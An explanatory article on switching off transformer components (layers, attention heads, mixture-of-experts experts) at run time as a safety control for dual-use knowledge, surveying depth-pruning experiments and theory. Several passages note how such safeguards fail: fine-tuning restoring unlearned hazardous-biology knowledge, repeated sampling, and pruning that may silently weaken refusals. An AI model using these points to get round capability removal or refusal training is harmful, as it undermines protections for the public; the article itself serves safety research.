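# Removing parts of a neural network at run time as a safety control

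## What it means to remove part of a network while it runs

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. Most current models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of similar layers, often several dozen. Structural ablation means running a trained network with a whole component, such as a layer, an attention head, a neuron or an expert, switched off or bypassed. A language model with some of its parts switched off will often still write sensible text.

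Researchers have mostly used structural ablation to find out what a component does, and engineers have used it to save computation. A newer proposal treats it as a safety measure. If a model's knowledge of virology was mainly in a few components, the company running the model could switch them off for the general public and leave them on for a vetted laboratory. Whether this would work depends on how much of the dangerous ability the model loses when those components are off, and on the collateral loss, which is the unintended decline in its other abilities.

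### Why the shortened model still runs

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Every layer then does two things. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately. The layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes a correction and adds it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

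Here h(l) is the token's vector when it reaches layer l, and F is what that layer computes. The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any point as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

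Deleting a layer means setting F to zero, which leaves h(l+1) = h(l). The next layer still receives a vector of the right length, so the model still runs, but its output may be worse. For example, the final vector of a three-layer model is h(1) + F1(h(1)) + F2(h(2)) + F3(h(3)). Without the second layer, it becomes h(1) + F1(h(1)) + F3(h(2)). The sum loses the F2 term, and F3 now receives h(2), which lacks the correction that F2 added throughout training.

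The experiment behind this idea predates the transformer. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single layers from trained image classifiers. In a conventional 15-layer network, where each layer's output replaces its input, any deletion reduced accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network, most deletions made no noticeable difference. They attributed this to the number of routes from input to output. A signal can pass through each residual block or around it, so n blocks give 2^n routes. Deleting one block closes half of them, whereas deleting a layer from the conventional network closes its only route.

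Transformers turned out to be similar. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) removed layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial.

Some newer models no longer use the plain formula. DeepSeek's report on its DeepSeek-V4 models (2026) describes a residual stream several vectors wide, with the update X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l)), where A, B and C are mixing matrices. Setting F to zero leaves B·X(l), so the model still runs, but B still mixes the streams at the deleted layer. Another design, attention residuals, gives each layer a weighted average of earlier outputs instead of their sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) defines the weights so that they add up to one, so removing a layer from the average raises the weight of all the others. Evidence from ordinary transformers may therefore not apply to these designs, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026)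 cautions that most interpretability tools assume a single stream.

### Layers, heads and neurons

Layer skipping bypasses chosen layers while later layers still run. *VALSE* (2026), a method for more efficient inference, writes this as a gate g in the residual formula, h + g·F(h), where g = 0 skips the layer. Early exit reads the answer from an intermediate layer and runs nothing after it. A 32-layer model has 32 possible exit points, while layer skipping can choose among about 4.3 billion subsets of layers to keep.

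Skipping a layer for some tokens but not others can leave attention without data it needs. Attention compares the current token with stored vectors, called keys and values, that each layer computed for earlier tokens. If an earlier token skipped layer 20, that layer has no stored keys and values for it when a later token runs the layer. *vSkipper* (2026) therefore has every layer compute keys and values for every token, skipped or not. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) does the same and also replaces the skipped layer with a small trained adapter, so the resulting model is not quite the original with a layer removed.

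An engineer can also remove smaller components. An attention part consists of many heads working in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues showed that its output is the sum of the heads' separate contributions, so one head can be removed while the rest are kept. Each neuron in the feed-forward part also adds its own term to that part's output, and setting the neuron's activation to zero removes that term.

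The effect of removing an attention head depends on where the code makes the cut. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited existing code that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's final output. The model has already mixed the heads together by that point, so the code deleted part of every head's contribution. Huang compared this with the correct cut, made before the mixing, on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The two methods' estimates of each head's importance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

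Zero may also be a value that a head never produces in normal operation, so some researchers substitute the head's average output. The choice made little difference in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). Removing five heads tied to school mathematics from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by 40.6 with zeros and by 36.3 with averages.

### Masking an expert

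Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many parallel feed-forward parts, called experts, instead of one, and a small router scores them for each token and runs only the few with the highest scores. This design allows the cleanest way to switch off part of a network. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, set the unwanted expert's score to minus infinity, let the router pick the top K from the rest, and rescale the chosen experts' weights to sum to one.

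Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, and K = 2. For one token, the router's scores are 2.3, 1.8, 1.1 and 0, which the softmax function turns into probabilities of about 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The operator then masks expert A.

| Expert | Score | Probability | Weight, all experts on | Score after masking A | Weight after masking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 0.50 | 0.625 | minus infinity | 0 |
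| B | 1.8 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 1.8 | 0.667 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.333 |
| D | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A, B and C would contribute 4, 2 and −1 to one coordinate of the stream, removing A lowers the layer's output there from 3.25 to 1. Only part of this change comes from losing A. The rest arises because B now counts for nearly twice as much and C runs on a token that it would normally never process.

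Other ways of switching A off give different results. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods. The first is to mask and re-route, as above. The second leaves A's place empty and B's weight unchanged, which gives 0.75 in the example. The third also leaves the place empty but scales B's weight up to one, which gives 2. The fourth fills the place with C but uses the raw probabilities, which gives 0.45.

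Whether the remaining experts' routing weights are rescaled can determine whether the model still works. Cheng and colleagues disabled half the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). The intact model scored 9.00. With half the experts disabled, it scored 17.21 when the remaining weights were left alone and 258,621.64 when they were rescaled to sum to one. The model had been trained with raw probabilities, so rescaling inflated the experts' output at every layer. In models trained with rescaled weights, such as Qwen3-30B, using raw probabilities did the most damage. The usual rescaling step is therefore right only for models trained with it, and a bad result after disabling an expert may come from mishandling the weights rather than from losing the expert.

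Some experts have no score to mask. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed rule assigns experts according to the token's identity, so an operator would have to rewrite that rule to remove an expert.

### How removal differs from other safeguards

Developers currently rely on refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and on filters, which are separate classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post on research by AE Studio with Anthropic, says that neither method changes the knowledge stored in the model, and that a determined attacker may get past them.

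Steering is closer to removal. In its common form, researchers record the residual stream in paired runs that differ in one respect, as *Metacognitive Steering* (2026) does, and use the difference as a direction to add to the stream in later runs. Every component still operates. The distinction between steering and removal is less clear with experts. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) steers a model by raising some experts' scores to just above the highest and lowering others to just below the lowest. Lowering the scores effectively masks those experts, provided enough others remain to fill the places.

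Switching off part of a network at run time also differs from deleting it permanently, which is called depth pruning when the parts are layers. Jin and colleagues found that masking experts and physically removing them gave the same test scores to within one standard error. But a mask leaves the weights intact, so whoever controls the software can lift it. This is convenient for a company that keeps the model on its own servers, but offers no protection once the full set of weights is public. Jin and colleagues therefore propose keeping the complete model for authorised users and publishing a copy with the experts removed.

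Switching off a component at run time requires no retraining, and the same stored model can serve different users with different settings. The Anthropic post describes a model with four removable modules, one for each category of sensitive knowledge, which gives sixteen configurations from a single training run. That run used gradient routing, a special training method in which chosen data may update only designated parameters. Filtering the training data instead would require a separate model for each configuration. If the knowledge really is confined to the removed module, a clever prompt can't retrieve it, whereas a model that only refuses to answer still contains the knowledge. Anthropic describes the work as preliminary, has not applied it to any production model, and acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

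### Five tests of a principled control

Almost any damage to a model will lower its score on some dangerous task, so a removal needs stronger evidence than a lower score to count as a safety control. The answers to five questions show whether it has that evidence.

There should be a prior reason to think that the removed part carries the behaviour, such as training that confined the relevant knowledge there or measurements on separate data that pointed to it. Without one, a search will always find something, since GPT-2 small alone has about 481 million possible sets of five heads and some will look impressive by luck. Huang guarded against this by choosing heads on half of the examples and testing them on the other half. Layer-importance scores, which rank layers by how little the model seems to depend on them, do not provide such a reason, because a layer can be dispensable without having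 anything to do with harm.

A size-matched random control tests whether the choice of components matters by removing the same number of randomly chosen ones. In one of Jin and colleagues' models, removing the designated experts lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing equally many random experts left it at 78.9%. This is good evidence that the choice of experts mattered. Huang's evidence is weaker. Removing the five chosen heads affected a copying task far more than removing random heads did, but the effect was not reliably specific to that task, and a larger rerun weakened the case further (p rose from 0.078 to 0.274).

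Researchers can miss severe collateral loss if they don't test generated answers. Many standard tests only require a model to rank a few given options, and a badly damaged model can still do that. When Cheng and colleagues switched off half the experts in OLMoE, a small open model, without rescaling or replacement, it scored 59.6% on WinoGrande, a two-option test where guessing gives 50%. On GSM8K, where the model must write out a solution, accuracy fell from 36.2% to zero.

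The effect of removing part of a network may not survive new inputs, repeated sampling or fine-tuning. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a user can ask again and get a different answer. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of yielding a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in a hundred attempts is 63%. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, is a harder test. Relearning tests use it to measure how quickly a removed ability returns. Jin and colleagues gave ordinary further training to a model that had undergone unlearning, which alters weights in place to suppress knowledge. The model's hazardous-biology score rose from 28.6%, close to guessing, to 77.4%, almost level with the original model.

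Testing can put an upper limit on the remaining risk, but that limit is above zero even if no harmful answers are observed. If a model gives no harmful answer to 300 independently drawn requests, the true rate of harmful answers could still be about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. An early-exit rule, which decides at which layer to stop, can come with a guarantee of this kind. But the guarantee covers only requests that resemble those in the sample, and an attacker can choose others.

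## Experiments that delete layers from finished models

Most of what researchers know about running a model without some of its layers comes from depth pruning, which means deleting whole layers from a finished model. Engineers have tried this to cut costs, using models that were not designed to lose layers. Deleting a layer gives the same output as bypassing it, so a pruned model's scores also show how the original would perform with those layers switched off at run time, provided that nobody retrained the remaining layers.

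### Block Influence and ShortGPT

There are far too many combinations of layers to test, so researchers need a quick way to rank layers. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, proposed a score called Block Influence. It rests on the assumption that a layer matters little if it barely changes the direction of the vectors passing through it:

BI(l) = 1 − average of [ h(l)·h(l+1) / (|h(l)| |h(l+1)|) ]

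The fraction is the cosine similarity of the layer's input and output vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average is taken over all tokens in a sample of text.

Suppose each vector has two numbers and the sample has two tokens. For the first token, the layer receives (3, 4), adds (1, −1) and passes on (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For the second token, the layer turns (5, 0) into (4, 3), with a similarity of 20/25, or 0.80. The average is 0.88, so the layer's Block Influence is 0.12. A layer that only doubled the length of every vector would score zero.

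Men and colleagues computed the layers' scores on text from a collection of books, then deleted the lowest-scoring layers without any repair training. They removed about a quarter of the layers from each of four models (nine of 32 in Llama-2-7B, ten of 40 in Llama-2-13B). The table gives the models' scores before and after the deletions.

| Model | Share removed | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | XSum |
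|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.1% | 47.78 → 41.24 | 45.39 → 43.96 | 19.40 → 0.67 |
| Llama-2-13B | 24.6% | 55.14 → 50.53 | 55.00 → 54.69 | 23.45 → 17.59 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 24.2% | 57.67 → 49.08 | 53.87 → 45.77 | 20.82 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 24.7% | 62.31 → 54.43 | 59.50 → 52.11 | 25.02 → 15.14 |

The pruned models kept between 85% and 92% of their average score, but the average understates the damage. On two of the thirteen benchmarks, the intact Llama-2 models scored about as well as guessing, so deleting layers could hardly lower their scores. Llama-2-13B lost almost nothing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, though the paper's introduction gives a lower figure for the pruned model, 52.2. On XSum, which tests summaries of news articles, both 7B models fell to nearly zero. Men and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulate when a model writes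 many tokens in a row. Replacing the deleted layers of Llama-2-7B with small trained modules raised its XSum score only to 4.89.

Deleting layers can make a model much worse at predicting ordinary text while barely changing its multiple-choice scores. When Men and colleagues deleted nine layers from a lower-precision version of Llama-2-7B, its perplexity rose from 8.03 to 40.78, while its MMLU score went from 43.17 to 43.35.

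### Angular distance and repair training

In the same month, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, published a method that removes a run of consecutive layers. They compared the vector entering the run with the vector leaving it, using only the last token of each text, because it is the only one whose vector can depend on the whole text. Their score is the angle between the two vectors as a fraction of a half turn:

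d = (1/π) · arccos(cosine similarity)

Suppose an engineer wants to remove three layers. Across layers 4 to 6, the last token's vector goes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), an angle of 16.3 degrees, so the distance d is 0.09. Across layers 7 to 9, it goes from (4, 3) to (5, 0), an angle of 36.9 degrees, so d is 0.20. The method would delete layers 4 to 6 rather than 7 to 9 because their distance is smaller. In practice, it averages the distance over many texts and considers every possible starting layer.

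Gromov and colleagues deleted layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and models from the Llama-2 and Qwen families. They usually "healed" the model afterward by fine-tuning it on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. As they removed more layers, MMLU accuracy stayed almost level, then dropped abruptly to 25%, the score for guessing. This happened after they removed 45–55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models. Llama-2-70B, which scores about 69% when intact, could lose nearly half its layers before its accuracy dropped.

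Any amount of pruning, however, made Llama-2-70B worse on GSM8K's mathematics problems and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Gromov and colleagues concluded that the deeper layers matter less for stored knowledge than for reasoning.

Gromov and colleagues also tried simply deleting the deepest layers, apart from the last one. Before healing, accuracy fell quickly towards chance and prediction loss rose steeply. After healing, this simpler method did about as well as the one based on angular distance. The healed result applies to a run-time switch only if the switch also loads the healed weights whenever the layers are off.

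### A layer that changes little can still matter

Both scores assume that a layer contributes little to the answer if it changes the residual stream only slightly. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that this assumption can fail completely. For any labelled dataset, one can build a transformer that answers every item correctly but answers every item wrongly once its lowest-scoring layer is deleted, even if that layer's score is arbitrarily close to zero. This is possible because later layers can amplify a tiny change. For example, a layer that turns (10, 0) into (10, 0.1) has a Block Influence of about 0.00005. If a later layer multiplies the second number by 200, the stream becomes (10, 20), but without the earlier layer it stays at (10, 0).

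A purpose-built network shows only that the failure is possible, but Hinostroza and colleagues also found a case in OLMo, an open 32-layer model. Layer 16 looks unimportant by its cosine similarity score. Removing that layer alone lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets, and on one science exam the model did no better than chance. They then compared the score with the measured change in accuracy for the 28 middle layers of three models. A reliable score would give a correlation near −1, but the correlations were −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo.

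The damage also depended on the task, so no single ranking of layers could fit both mathematics and programming. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and by about 1% on a programming dataset. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral improved mathematics by about 25% and worsened programming by about 6%.

Hinostroza and colleagues therefore ranked layers by how much accuracy the model lost without each one, deleted the least harmful one, and measured the rest again. This takes hours, compared with minutes for cosine similarity, but it produced better models. With 22% of its layers deleted, LLaMA-3-8B still scored above 75% on HellaSwag, compared with 79% when intact, so part of the loss in reasoning that Gromov and colleagues had found came from choosing the wrong layers.

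Healing also narrowed these differences. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers at random and then fine-tuned the model, it scored close to the carefully pruned ones. They used the test data to choose the best stage of fine-tuning, which may have raised all the healed scores somewhat. Even so, a good score after healing is weak evidence that the right layers were deleted.

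### The same model with different calibration data

Researchers score the layers on a set of data called calibration data. Hinostroza and colleagues found that changing this data could undo most of the benefit of measuring accuracy directly. They removed 25% of LLaMA-3-8B without repair and tested it on eight benchmarks, where the intact model averages 69.99. The average was 65.04 when they chose which layers to remove using a mixture of training questions from all eight benchmarks, 63.18 when they used one easy science exam, and 50.23 when they used C4, a large collection of web text.

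Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, studied this dependence in three models of about 8 billion parameters: LLaMA-3, LLaMA-3.1 and Qwen3. They removed seven or nine layers without retraining. In one set-up they looked for the layers whose removal least raised the model's perplexity on C4, and in the other, for those whose removal least weakened its preference for the right answer to commonsense questions. They ran seven search methods in each set-up, from scoring every layer once to elaborate searches over combinations of layers.

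The layers chosen using web text clustered in the middle and later part of the network, while those chosen using commonsense questions were more scattered. The next table shows Qwen3-8B after a step-by-step search removed nine layers.

| Test | Intact | Layers chosen on web text | Layers chosen on commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 86.57 | 44.92 | 85.60 |
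| ARC-Easy (science) | 80.93 | 63.93 | 58.67 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.69 | 71.27 | 65.02 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 74.94 | 54.62 | 51.76 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 67.72 | 54.14 | 59.59 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 56.66 | 37.20 | 40.02 |
| Average accuracy | 74.09 | 54.35 | 60.11 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 15.64 | 27.56 | 966.60 |

The two versions of the model differ by 5.76 points on average, the largest gap that Kim and colleagues found between the set-ups. Their scores on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, differ much more, by 41 points. The version that can barely predict ordinary text answers these questions almost as well as before, while the other does worse than random guessing.

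The choice of search method moved average accuracy by up to 7.51 points, somewhat more than the choice of set-up did, so these results don't show that calibration matters more than everything else. Kim and colleagues also changed the data and the scoring rule together, so they cannot tell which caused the difference, and they ran each condition with a single random seed. The calibration questions came from the training sets of several commonsense benchmarks, which probably improved accuracy on similar test questions.

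Other evidence suggests that similarity scores can produce a stable list of layers to delete. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, chose layers by the similarity of their inputs and got the same seven whether they calibrated on C4 or on Wikipedia text, with 32 to 512 samples. Both sources are general prose, so this is a mild test. Hinostroza and colleagues likewise found that cosine-based pruning of LLaMA-3-8B gave an average of about 60 whatever the calibration set. But a stable list may still contain layers that some task needs, since the scores don't measure task performance.

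### The same model with a different test of redundancy

Researchers often call two layers redundant when they seem to do the same job. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares two tests for this, using neighbouring layers A and B, which normally run in that order. The replacement test copies one layer's weights over the other's, so the model runs A twice or B twice. The interchange test swaps the layers, so the model runs B and then A. Both tests measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move from their original values. If they barely move, the pair counts as similar and one of the two layers becomes a candidate for deletion.

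On Qwen3-8B, removing the layers chosen by the interchange test (15, 17 and 20) raised perplexity by 10.2%, while removing those chosen by the replacement test (28, 31 and 32) raised it by 48.1%. Removing three layers at random raised it by 17.2%, so the replacement test did worse than chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing three layers raised perplexity by 40.3% with the interchange test, 39.1% with the replacement test and 40.4% with random selection, so neither test did much better than chance. When Garcia removed five layers from the same model, perplexity rose by about 85% with either test and by 142% with random selection.

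Block Influence did far worse on Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the layers it selected (2, 3 and 5) raised perplexity by 489.5%. This is hard to reconcile with the original ShortGPT work, in which the dispensable layers of Llama-2-7B were mostly in the middle and later part of the model. The model, the text or a detail of the implementation could explain the discrepancy. Garcia's main comparison also relies on perplexity over about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text, with only one random set of layers for each number of layers removed.

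### Differences between model families

Gromov and colleagues had already noticed that the Qwen models, unlike the rest, failed after losing only a fifth of their layers. Looking for a reason, Yun and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between the inputs of every pair of layers in a model and took the negative base-2 logarithm of the result. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.149 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.685, which correspond to average similarities of about 0.45 and 0.62. In Llama, OLMo and Mistral, a layer resembled mainly its neighbours, while in Qwen the resemblance extended across much of the network.

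Yun and colleagues' pruning method groups similar layers and spreads the deletions across the groups. When set to remove seven layers, it removed layer 10 and layers 22 to 27 from Llama-3.1-8B, and layers 3, 11, 20 and 29 to 32 from Qwen3-8B. On Llama, its average accuracy over nine tasks was about the same as ShortGPT's (57.21 against 57.10, from 67.79 intact). On Qwen, it reached 56.65 against ShortGPT's 51.50, from 68.06 intact, and its perplexity was 27.92 against 262.67. The number of layers removed mattered as well as the model family, and a cut that looks safe may be only two layers short of a large loss of accuracy. When Yun and colleagues used ShortGPT on Llama, accuracy fell from 57.10 with seven layers removed to 41.30 with nine.

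The late layers that Yun and colleagues removed from Qwen3-8B largely overlap with the region where deletions did serious damage in Garcia's experiment. Another comparison by Yun and colleagues suggests why the results differ. An older method that selects layers by perplexity removed seven layers, mostly from 15 to 21. It gave a better perplexity (21.06) but a worse average accuracy (54.87) than their own method. Which layers Qwen3-8B can lose therefore depends on whether the goal is to preserve text prediction or answers to commonsense questions.

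Which model family appears to have widespread similarity between layers also depends on the measure. Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, compared layers in thirteen models using centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange a set of texts. They report that highly similar non-adjacent pairs outnumber highly similar adjacent pairs by 3.6 to 15.9 times. Much of that ratio reflects the greater number of non-adjacent pairs, since a 36-layer model has 595 of them and only 35 adjacent pairs. The share of non-adjacent pairs that are highly similar is more informative, and it works out to about 81% for Llama-3.1-8B and 22% for Qwen3-8B. By this measure, Llama is the family with widespread similarity, the reverse of what Yun and colleagues found.

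Usama and Jung then halved the depth of every model, keeping one layer from each group of similar layers, and fine-tuned what was left. Perplexity was lower than with ShortGPT's choice of layers on twelve of the thirteen models but higher on Mistral-7B, and no rule for choosing layers has yet worked best in every case.

The best evidence that redundancy extends across input types and tasks comes from speech. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (Moumen, Sun and Woodland, 2026) studied systems in which a speech encoder feeds a pretrained language model. Angular distance identified nearly the same removable layers for written text and for speech. The layers chosen for removal using speech recognition could also be removed for translation. Removing 32.1% of the layers lowered the French-to-English BLEU score from 39.03 to 36.12, whichever task had guided the choice. Removing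 43.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's layers raised its error rate on clean recordings only from 2.65% to 3.28%.

Those figures depend on healing, and without it errors often rose by more than half. Transcription and translation are also similar tasks, since both require the model to reproduce what a speaker said. The agreement between them is evidence that a list can transfer between tasks, but it is weak evidence for tasks as different as mathematics and programming, where Hinostroza and colleagues saw the ranking change.

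### What a list of removable layers is worth to an operator

A deletion experiment can show that a model without certain layers still performs about as well on average on the tested tasks, but this doesn't prove that those layers do nothing. Someone who tested OLMo without layer 14 only on programming would have concluded that the layer was redundant and missed the loss in mathematics.

These experiments also don't test safety. Their benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, text prediction and speech, but not refusals or harmful answers, which other researchers have since measured in a model pruned with ShortGPT. Refusing harmful requests may depend on layers that can be removed with little effect on other tasks. An operator who switched off layers published as "safe to remove" could therefore weaken the model's refusals without seeing any change in its exam scores.

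An operator also can't approve layers for removal one at a time and then remove them in any combination. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that removing layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1% and removing layer 15 raised it by 5.4%, but removing both raised it by 11.8%, more than the sum of the two. Hinostroza and colleagues found that as they deleted more layers, some layers became more important and others less. A company that offers several switches therefore has to test the combinations its customers will use.

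Updating the model can also make the list out of date. When Moumen and colleagues fine-tuned the language model in one of their speech systems, the share of layers that the system could lose within the permitted rise in errors fell from 28.6% to 17.9%. This happened even though the layers had become more alike by angular distance, which should have made them easier to remove. An operator would therefore need to repeat the tests after each round of fine-tuning and include the safety behaviour in what they measure.

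## Theory and internal measurements of why layers can be spared

Deletion experiments show which layers a model can lose, but not why it can lose them. The best-known explanation starts from normalisation, a step that rescales a token's vector to a standard size. The original transformer added each layer's output to the residual stream and then normalised the sum (Post-LN). Most current language models use Pre-LN instead. A Pre-LN layer works on a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the stream itself, which keeps its full size:

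h(l+1) = h(l) + F(norm(h(l)))

### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that Pre-LN makes deep layers ineffective. Each layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. This copy is about the same size at every layer, so the layers' outputs don't automatically grow with depth. But the stream grows, because each layer adds to it and nothing scales it back down, so later updates tend to be a smaller fraction of it.

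Suppose an early layer receives (1, 0) and adds (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), points 45 degrees away from the input. A late layer receives (100, 0) and adds (0, 5). Its update is five times as large, but the result, (100, 5), points only 2.9 degrees away from the input. The next layer normalises what it receives. Scaled to length one, the two results are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.999, 0.050), so the late layer acts almost like the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged.

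To make this precise, Sun and colleagues track the variance of the numbers in the stream. They assume that inputs and weights are independent and normally distributed around zero. The variance at layer l is then proportional to a product over all earlier layers k:

(1 + 1/σ(1)) · (1 + 1/σ(2)) · … · (1 + 1/σ(l−1))

Here σ(k) is the standard deviation at layer k. They show that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. They also put an upper limit on how strongly the final output can respond to a change in the first layer's input. Each layer multiplies that limit by 1 + A/σ + B/σ², where A and B are constants. If the variance grows exponentially, these factors approach one so quickly that the limit stays below a fixed number however many layers the model has. If the variance grows linearly, the limit keeps rising with depth.

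The conclusion that very deep layers become the identity therefore holds only at the exponential end of the range. With the unknown constants set to one and a starting variance of 1, the product formula gives variances of 2, 3.4 and 5.3 at the next three layers and about 37 at the twelfth. This growth is closer to the square of the depth than to an exponential. Sun and colleagues measured a variance of up to 175 in the last layer of a real 12-layer model with 130 million parameters. Later work such as *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) still presents exponential growth as the established cause.

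Sun and colleagues also deleted single layers from DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-2-13B. Deleting any one of many layers after the 18th had little effect on MMLU. In BERT-Large, an older Post-LN model, the deep layers mattered more than the early ones. BERT differs from the other models in many ways, so Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in normalisation. The Post-LN model could spare its early layers, and the Pre-LN model could spare most layers after the first. This is the best evidence for the theory, but the models were tiny. They were tested on a science exam on which a Pre-LN model nearly twice their size scored only 40% after fine-tuning, so they had little accuracy to lose.

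If growing variance is why deep layers can be spared, restraining it should make them more useful. Sun and colleagues multiplied the normalised copy at layer l by 1/√l, so layer 25 works on a vector one-fifth of the usual size. In the small model, this kept the variance in deep layers below about 25, and deleting a deep layer did more damage than it did without the scaling. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the scaling lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71.

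An independent test did not confirm that the change brings late layers into use. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) used the same scaling to train models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, which reached their best predictions at an earlier layer than ordinary models did. Late layers did come into use when training started with a shallow model and copies of its middle layers were repeatedly inserted. On a synthetic reasoning task, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, whereas the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also hurt the grown models more.

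The grown models used Pre-LN too, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation. Extra depth does seem to bring diminishing returns under Pre-LN. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), Pre-LN models stopped improving beyond 256 layers, but models with Sun and colleagues' scaling got worse beyond 96. Two models with the same architecture may tolerate different deletions because their developers trained them differently.

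### Large models in which later layers matter more

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, removed one layer at a time from the 80-layer models Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B and measured perplexity on web text. Deleting a layer at the very start of the network raised perplexity above 10,000. After that, the damage increased with depth, although by the curse-of-depth account it should have decreased.

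They repeated the test on two models of their own, one using Pre-LN and the other a design called KEEL, which normalises the stream after every update:

h(l+1) = norm(α·h(l) + F(norm(h(l))))

The damage increased with depth in both models. The main difference was that losing early layers damaged KEEL more than it did the Pre-LN model. KEEL isn't a clean test of the theory because Chen and Wei set α to the number of attention and feed-forward parts in the model, which keeps each update small relative to the stream.

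The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement with Sun and colleagues. Men and colleagues had already found that deleting layers could raise perplexity sharply without lowering an MMLU score. In Garcia's experiment on Qwen3-8B, removing three late layers raised perplexity more than removing random ones, which agrees with Chen and Wei. But *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), which compared several tasks, metrics and model families, reports that early layers matter most for likelihood and retrieval, and middle-to-deep layers for reasoning and generation. The finding on likelihood is hard to reconcile with Chen and Wei's perplexity results. Model size may also matter, since the two open models Chen and Wei tested are at least five times as large as the ones from which Sun and colleagues deleted layers.

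### How much similarity the architecture produces by itself

Some similarity between layers would appear even if every layer did something new. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculated how much. They define effective depth as

D = L / (1 + 2·Σ (1 − k/L)·ρ(k))

where L is the number of layers, ρ(k) is the average similarity of the stream at layers k steps apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. If the stream at each layer had nothing in common with the stream at any other, D would equal L. If it were the same everywhere, D would be 1.

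Gahtan and colleagues measure the similarity between layers with centered kernel alignment. In a three-layer model where every layer adds an equal amount of completely new information, the similarity is 1/2 between the stream after layer 1 and the stream after layer 2, 1/3 between layers 1 and 3, and 2/3 between layers 2 and 3. The average is ρ(1) = 7/12 for layers one apart and ρ(2) = 1/3 for layers two apart, so the effective depth D is 1.5. In general, such a model with L layers has an effective depth of 2L/(L+1), which is always below 2.

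Fifteen of the sixteen models that Gahtan and colleagues measured fell below this reference value, by 20% to 44%. Those with at least 7 billion parameters had effective depths between 1.15 and 2.30, despite having 32 to 64 layers. Gahtan and colleagues conclude that the redundancy is "architectural rather than a training pathology". As support, they report that weakening the residual connection in a small 12-layer model raised its effective depth substantially only when the change was large enough to disrupt training.

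Training still has some influence. In Pythia-1.4B, the gap below the reference shrank from 44% to 26% during training. The size of the gap varies between model families, and most of it arises because different layers make similar updates.

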